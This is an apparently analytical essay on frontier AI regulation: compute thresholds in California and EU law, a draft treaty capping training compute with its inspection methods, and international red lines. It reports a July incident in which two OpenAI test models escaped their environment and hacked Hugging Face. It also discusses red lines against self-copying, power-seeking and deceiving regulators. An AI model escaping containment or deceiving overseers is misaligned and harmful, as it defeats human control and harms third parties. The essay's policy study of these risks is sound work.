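The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation. They also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to check whether the compute threshold covers the right models.

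New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper considers mandatory disclosure the right starting point for such a fast-moving technology. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the questions California has to settle as it applies its law.

Several proposals from 2026 use the lower number. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would treat models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Hashim (2026), however, called the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in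 *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. So a law's strictness depends at least as much on the duties it imposes as on where it sets the compute line.

California's SB 27, introduced in early December, would pair the same 10²⁵ with a test of spending. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would apply to a company that has trained at least one model above the line and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past twelve months. The company could use only a set share of its compute for that research, and would have to wait for a time before a new model could help with it. (Lifland and his colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.)

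| Rule | Line, in operations | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
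| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on each model, report critical incidents; large companies publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026 | 10²⁵ | Safety rules for frontier models | Draft |
| California SB 27, 2026 | 10²⁵ and $1 billion a year in research spending | Limit the compute used for AI research, delay the use of new models in it | Bill |

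Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is above the European line and below the Californian one.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. He gave no figures for individual models. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he also thinks that much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, *backslashN's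 Shortform*, 2026).

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks they probably used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the company's Opus 4 models but now thinks several of them fell below 10²⁶. If that is right, a careful outsider overestimated the training compute of those models, which were on public sale, by a factor of three or more.

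Anthropic, too, had expected more new models to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. It told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that its Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's note about this in March 2025. Twenty-one months later, most new models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

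The disclosure points to a gap in SB 53, which requires a report only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with one model above that threshold remains a frontier developer, but it can release a smaller model that advances the frontier without reporting on it. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, had called 10²⁶ a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs, but he can't be sure because the others keep their figures secret.

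McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶ line for leaving out the year's best-known accident. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked for different changes. It wants developers to monitor models that are still in training or evaluation, and the law to cover break-ins that compromise a third party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Quiroz-Gutierrez says the existing reporting duty applies mainly when a loss of control causes injury or damage, so lowering the compute line alone might not have made the break-in reportable.

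### Why a fixed number drifts

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At eight months per halving, the requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a line of 10²⁶ drawn in October 2023 would have had to fall to 10²⁵ by early 2026 to catch models of the same ability. Anthropic began recommending 10²⁵ in June. At the fastest estimated rate, the line would have had to reach 10²⁵ by March 2025, and at the slowest, by September 2027.

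DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is an example of such savings. It has 671 billion weights, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so only those count in the formula. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well below even the European line and less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 outscored on most of DeepSeek's tests.

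In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important improvements from the same period and found that small models had gained far less than the usual estimates imply. Most of the gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This is mildly reassuring for regulators, because better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. For 2026, Nesov guesses that new pretraining techniques have cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three.

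Outsiders can't always tell how a developer saved compute. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three families of models from 2021 and 2023, none of them trained on other models' outputs. Gopher, the oldest, needed roughly a tenth of the compute the other two used to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning, and its published description doesn't obviously explain why. This is only one test, but it suggests that careful data selection and engineering can save as much compute as a named invention.

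A compute line doesn't stop researchers from finding these improvements, either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them would have been possible even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. Others, such as better ways of spreading work over many chips, need a lot of hardware but only for a short time, so a limit on total operations would barely affect them.

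Developers can also save compute through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a 32-billion-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.008 per cent of the European line. The smaller model gained much of R1's skill at mathematics, but the formula does not count any of R1's training compute towards its total. The AI Act partly addresses this by counting compute used to generate training data. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if making them cost more than $5 million. Neither rule is easy to apply to a company that collects a rival's outputs through an ordinary subscription.

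Reinforcement learning changes how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) was better at most tasks than GPT-4.5 (February 2025) but probably took less compute to train, because OpenAI put more of the effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. The European and Californian rules both count the compute used in this stage. It is harder to count than pretraining compute, because the model may make hundreds of attempts at a task and learn from only a few, and a rule has to specify whether the compute for the other attempts counts. McCandlish's totals are low even though they include this stage.

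No threshold counts the compute that a model uses after training. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a small model extra time on mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, and it outperformed a model 14 times larger that used the same total compute. The advantage disappeared on the hardest problems. But on tasks that a model can already sometimes do, a user with a large budget can get better results from it than its training compute suggests.

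### The case for keeping a compute line

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use tests of those models to decide what precautions they need. No other measure is as easy to calculate before a model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom convened after his veto, likewise preferred compute to other measures of a model's cost. It recommended combining compute with other measures and ensuring that the state could change the threshold or replace the measure.

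A filter can catch a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. If it catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork. This expense isn't trivial, since the technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller companies may be unable to absorb the cost of stronger safeguards. If the filter misses a dangerous model, the model may be released without anyone outside the company examining it. When the duties are light, that argues for a low line with an easy exemption, which is close to the European design. Sacks's complaint is fair in the long run, since a well-funded start-up can already afford $14 million and chips keep getting cheaper. But adding a test of company size, as SB 53 and SB 27 both do, largely answers it. Spending is a better test than revenue, because a company can have a lot of investors' money and almost no revenue. A proposed ballot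 measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists compute beside a company's valuation, capital raised, research budget, revenue and number of staff.

A low general line still misses specialised models. Evo 2, a DNA model released in February 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. That is 22 times the biological line in Biden's order but less than a quarter of the European line. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here, and only a separate line or a test of the model would address it.

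California may also come to rely less on the compute threshold. Officials now recommend baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). McCandlish still considers compute important but wants regulators to look as well at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

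### Can governments share one number?

In the 1990s governments kept raising their limits on computers to exempt machines that anyone could buy. The right direction is less clear for training compute, because it depends on the limit's purpose. A limit meant to catch a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, has to fall as training becomes more efficient. But if the purpose is to watch the most advanced models because nobody yet knows what they can do, the limit has to follow the frontier, which for years moved upwards. Two governments with these different purposes could agree on 10²⁵ operations today and disagree within two years, even if neither has changed its view of the danger.

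A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI's extrapolation from early 2025 gave about 30 models above 10²⁶ within two years. Both forecasts assume that training runs will keep getting larger, and Anthropic's figures suggest that the forecasts for 10²⁶ are too high, at least for one leading developer.

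Governments also revise their compute thresholds by different procedures. The Commission can change the European threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California must pass a new statute to change its threshold, although SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027. The American federal threshold lasted fifteen months because it depended on one president's order.

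Different compute thresholds are tolerable for rules about testing and disclosure. A company that sells worldwide can prepare for the lowest threshold, and regulators with higher ones can read what it publishes for the others. A shared threshold would matter much more if developers needed permission to cross it or had to stop there, because they would have a reason to move their largest training runs to the country that was slowest to update its threshold.

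Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that would adjust automatically. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Governments could agree on this formula once instead of negotiating each revision. But because the threshold would rise with the largest run, the rule would stop covering older abilities as they became cheap to train. Somebody would also have to know the size of the largest run. McCandlish said that publishing even rough totals would hurt Anthropic competitively, so most companies would probably give theirs only to a regulator that kept them confidential. Before governments could compare those totals, they would have to agree on what to count, such as whether to include discarded attempts in reinforcement learning and data made by other models.

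## A draft treaty that caps AI training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from November 2025 that would turn the compute threshold into a ban. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that prohibits training runs above a fixed number of operations and stops most research into making general-purpose AI more capable. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Their text is the most detailed available, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

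The treaty's drafters want to keep anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They think that nobody using today's methods can reliably give an AI particular goals, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be enough reason to stop. A government that doubts this might still want a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or of a rival's AI upsetting nuclear deterrence. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI systems, and companies could still develop narrow ones for medicine or driving.

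### The caps and who controls them

| Training compute | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, access to all code and data, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
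| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The cap is so low that, by the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times the cap. Like the lawmakers, the drafters settled for limiting compute because nobody can test a model before it exists. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they chose a number that they think is safe with current algorithms and leaves some margin for better ones.

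Other proposals set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that specify a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the threshold at 10²⁵, and two others set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher than this draft does. This wide range suggests that the thresholds mostly reflect how cautious each group wants to be.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its only initial members, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body under it would keep the list of approved training techniques and propose changes to the caps. In an emergency its director could change a cap alone, but only for thirty days, after which either country could veto the change. Other states that joined would have little say, since amendments would take effect once the Council agreed on them. They would get access to AI chips, which parties to the treaty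 could not sell to outsiders without special permission. Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, could declare itself bound without signing, much as it accepts nuclear inspections although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The ban on research

A cap on compute would not limit AI for long if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research into training methods that produce more capable models or use less compute, into training spread over many sites, and into better AI chips. The technical body would class each topic as prohibited or controlled. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and governments would monitor controlled research.

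To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But they also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and they admit that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

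Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but defend this restriction as necessary. They also accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and to concentrate computing in a few places. They argue that a race would be worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligent system. Only readers who think such a system is likely soon will find this persuasive.

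### What an inspector could see

Take a training run that just reaches the cap. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run needs

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

A thousand chips would take 29 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the rent would be about $1.4 million. The drafters assume 8-bit arithmetic and busier chips, which cuts the time to 12 days. The last column below follows the analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten.

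| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | A very large building with its own heavy power supply |
| 10,000 | 3 days | About 10 megawatts, with cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 9½ months | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
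| 16 | 5 years | Nothing distinctive |

Within 120 days, members would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and put it in a facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely if necessary. Smaller clusters could stay outside these facilities because they would need years to reach the cap, as the last row shows. However, developers could get around the rule by training one model on many small clusters at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies progress in such distributed training as the main problem with exempting small sites.

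Suppose the thousand chips are in a registered data centre. An inspector could count them, identify their type, and measure how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. None of this would directly show what the chips are computing, and a month of heavy use could mean that the site serves a popular chatbot. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow connections at sites meant only to run models. Otherwise they would need the operator's account of the work, and could rerun a sample of that work to check whether the results match.

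| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites of about 10,000 chips or more | Works now, but poorly for smaller sites |
| Sales records and chip registers | Who bought which chips | Records exist, with gaps; there is no global register |
| Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras | Number and type of chips at a known site | Available; nuclear inspectors use similar equipment |
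| Measurements of power and network traffic | Roughly, whether chips are training a model or running one | Needs development |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the operator's account is true | Needs development |
| Mechanisms built into chips | Location and type of work, checked remotely | Years away in a form secure against governments |

For the last of these, the drafters rely on a 2024 estimate of two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress more than a year later. In the meantime, the treaty would require owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot establish what it is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes the treaty enforceable at known sites, and they are probably right. But the less mature the inspection methods are, the more ordinary computing the treaty would shut down.

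Tracking new chips also looks feasible. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the finest circuits. Under the draft treaty, a factory that refused monitoring would have to stop producing AI chips.

Chips that are already hidden are a much harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below. They acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner but matched only 15 per cent to a particular building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the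 rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A site with 10,000 chips could break the cap in three days, but it would not have built anything new, because models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations are already on sale. To reach 10²⁶, it would have to run undetected for more than nine months. The best argument for setting the cap so far below the frontier is that it leaves time to detect a violation before the site gets that far.

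### Suspicion and force

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to give access within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The drafters modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its most important rule. An inspection would need the Council's consensus to go ahead, whereas under the Convention it goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own territory.

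The drafters seem to rely on other means between those two. Each country would use its own spies and satellites for verification, and the technical body would have to pass on everything it learned. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

If a state appeared to be building superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then cyber sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. The Council would review each strike, but it would again need consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any finding against themselves. States outside the treaty would not be bound by this agreement and might well retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites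 ever since, which is discouraging for a treaty that depends on inspection.

### A treaty that pauses only after a bad result

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder agreement called a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It also sets a compute threshold, but crossing it would trigger audits instead of a ban. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up would test each model periodically during development. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, because the model might escape control or help someone cause a disaster, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and companies that rent out computing power would have to know their customers and report how much they use.

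The treaty would cover military and civilian models and would need both the United States and China. Some earlier proposals exempt a joint international laboratory from their limits, but Scholefield and colleagues do not. They leave the institutes to set the threshold, since proposals they reviewed had suggested starting regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

This design would interfere far less with harmless work, and much of it could begin soon, because British and American institutes have already tested models together. But it depends on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive. Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A pause would also come after the developer had trained at least part of the dangerous model, when somebody could already steal it.

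Testing also raises a problem of trust, because the most thorough tests need access to a model's weights, and a government may give that access only to its own institute. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on American models, and vice versa, whereas under a ban on compute each side could at least count the other's chips.

### How the limits would end

Most people who propose a halt expect it to end eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could lift the limits once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. There would also need to be good protection against misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

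*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) draws on earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer for guidance. None of them includes a condition that would void the whole treaty. They mostly set out how one dissatisfied member can leave. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

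Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps training compute, and uses personal judgement to grade possible conditions for raising the cap on four criteria. A condition should be accurate, so that it is met only when the danger has fallen. It should be verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether it is met. It should leave members enough sovereignty that they will sign and stay, and it helps if a similar condition has worked before.

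| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
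| Decide the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Every condition for lifting the cap has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer by then, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Progress in safety matters most, but somebody has to judge it. A panel of experts could do so, but a government that fears mass unemployment more than rogue AI might reject the panel's verdict. A record free of incidents would be easy to check, but somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. The good behaviour of today's systems is also weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

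Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The members would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If there were no such country, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

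Scher and colleagues want a treaty of unlimited duration. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. The plans differ more in how they handle disagreement. Either the United States or China could keep the draft's caps in place indefinitely by refusing to raise them, whereas under Finke's plan a country that wanted the caps gone could refuse every proposed condition and extension until the five years ran out. A government worried mainly about superintelligence should prefer the draft, and one worried about being trapped in a bad agreement should prefer Finke's plan, so the two seem unlikely to sign the same text.

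### Objections to a cap

Dasdan argues that states cannot restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, because any developer can describe its work as civilian. The draft treaty avoids this problem by applying the same cap to every developer, civilian or military.

The same difficulty arises with the exceptions, however. The technical body would have to decide whether a very large model for scientific discovery was narrow enough to allow. The draft also permits less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, including military data centres, because no army would accept the full procedure. The draft raises the concern that other members would find this unfair. A more serious concern is that a government that meant to cheat would do so at these sites.

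Economic rivalry might defeat a treaty even if military rivalry did not. Nuclear weapons have little commercial value, but almost every advance in AI could bring profit as well as power. Dasdan expects either motive alone to drive development. A cap on every member would remove part of this problem, because no member's companies would fall behind another's, and they could all keep selling the models they have. But all of them would still forgo growth. Scher and colleagues accept that loss, along with the end of America's lead and costs to industry and financial markets, in order to avoid something worse. Governments that don't share their estimate of the danger have no reason to accept these losses.

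Dasdan, who presents these comparisons as qualitative judgements, adds that governments limited poison gas and nuclear weapons after seeing what they did. Armies used gas on a large scale in 1915, and a treaty against using it followed in 1925. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. A treaty on superintelligence would have to come before the harm. The drafters reply, with more hope than argument, that leaders would act if they understood the risk.

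The strongest objection to the cap itself is that dangerous training may eventually need very little compute. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations when the treaty takes effect would need about 10²³ two years later and 10²² after a little more than four. It would then fall below even the monitored band, and 16 unregistered chips could train it in 18 days. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that compute requirements are still falling.

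The technical body could keep lowering the caps. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold accordingly whenever a model matches an earlier one's test scores with less compute. The technical body could gather some of the evidence for this by testing models trained in the draft's monitored band. But enforcing a lower cap also means looking for smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail. Lower caps would also apply to more people who are doing nothing dangerous.

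So the cap depends on the ban on research, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. The drafters warn that without the ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt whether anybody could or should monitor those. Even a ban that worked most of the time might fail suddenly if it missed one major discovery. By one estimate they cite, the transformer design alone cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress.

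The drafters left another gap, which has probably widened since. The draft lets people run existing models fairly freely, because in August 2025 it was not obvious that those models could speed up work on superintelligence. If they could, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as what developers train, which the drafters consider much harder. California's SB 27 limits the use of new models for AI research, on the assumption that such use is already a practical concern.

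Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They describe a slower route that would begin with a joint declaration by the United States and China and secure lines between their officials. The two governments would then exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of very large training runs, and only later negotiate caps. Scher and colleagues also think that delay makes a treaty harder to enforce, because chips keep spreading and governments may build large secret data centres in the meantime.

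## Red lines and tests for dangerous capabilities

A cap on training compute restricts every large model, whatever its developer wants it for. Many scientists and campaigners would rather leave the general technology alone and prohibit a few specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They call these prohibitions red lines. The chemical and biological weapons conventions also allow a technology and ban certain purposes, but some red lines for AI would apply to what a model does or can do, regardless of intent.

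### From a scientists' statement to a global call

In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed on five red lines, which they published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly approve and help;
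- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other lines.

The other red lines depend on the ban on deception, because nobody can enforce a limit on a model that reliably deceives its testers. The scientists wanted governments to register models above certain levels of compute or ability, and developers to prove that their models would not cross the red lines. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that they presented the idea to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. At a later meeting in Venice, they also proposed emergency agreements between national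 safety authorities (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, along with Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and to publish a framework explaining those thresholds by the next summit. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below them. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

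In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, asked governments to turn such promises into an international agreement. In their *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they set a deadline of the end of 2026 and sought "robust enforcement mechanisms" for the agreement. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a former head of the OPCW.

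Governments have not met that goal. The organisers had suggested a fairly modest result for 2026: a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to start them. In late September 2026 the organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris in November, but it contains no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

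The parallel effort on autonomous weapons is also late. Guterres had wanted a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control (UN News, 2025), but the day after his November appeal he was still urging states to begin negotiating one (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### Uses, behaviours and abilities

A red line on use restricts people, while a red line on behaviour restricts the model, which must not cross it even if a user tells it to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, gives both kinds of red line for several dangers. The table adds two dangers from the Global Call that fit only one column.

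| Danger | Red line on use | Red line on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Nobody may use AI for mass surveillance of public places | A model must not track a neighbour's movements, even for a user worried about security |
| Impersonation | Nobody may direct a model to pose as a particular person | A model must never claim to be human |
| Biological weapons | Nobody may use AI to make one, which the 1975 convention already covers | A model must refuse detailed practical help |
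| Nuclear launch | No army may hand the decision to AI | |
| Self-copying | | A model must not copy itself without permission |

Governments have found it easier to accept limits on how AI is used. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. Neither is binding, and nobody checks compliance.

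Campaigners also differ over what to prohibit. The Global Call's organisers endorse no list, but they report that six subjects came up at all their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, names biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems. It argues that human rights law already restricts such practices. A government that relies on mass surveillance could sign an agreement on the six subjects and reject one based on *Drawing the Line*.

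Some red lines described as limits on behaviour are limits on ability, which are stricter. Under the IDAIS wording, no system should be able to copy itself, even if it never does. A model that could explain how to grow a virus but refuses to would comply with a limit on behaviour but not with a limit on ability. If the model runs on a company's servers, a limit on behaviour may be enough, because the company can watch for people who try to get round the refusal. If the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing, so only a limit on ability offers much protection.

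Other proposed lines depend on more than the model. One of the Global Call's examples is the uncontrolled release of models that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. This danger is real, but no test of a model alone could show that it outpaces defenders, because that also depends on how fast software makers fix flaws.

### From a phrase to a pass mark

Taken literally, "no help with biological weapons" would stop a model from explaining what a virus is. The IDAIS version is better because it prohibits only a substantial increase in someone's ability, but it leaves open how much is substantial. Somebody has to make a series of choices to turn the phrase into a rule that two laboratories would apply in the same way.

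1. Who is getting the help, and with what? A novice copying a known pathogen is a different case from an expert designing a new one.
2. What would that person manage without the model? Only the additional help counts, so testers need a comparison group with textbooks and a search engine.
3. What should the testers measure? Multiple-choice questions are cheap, written plans are more realistic, and laboratory work is the most realistic and by far the slowest.
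4. What result is too high? An agreement might specify, for instance, that novices with the model must not complete the work more than twice as often as novices without it.
5. What must the developer do then? It might add safeguards, delay the release or stop training, and somebody has to have the power to make it do so.

The essay on the OECD's site suggests starting with one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then narrowing the grey area between them. This is easier for a model copying itself, which is an identifiable act, than for "power-seeking", which is much vaguer. A model that requests more computing power to finish a harmless job is also increasing its resources.

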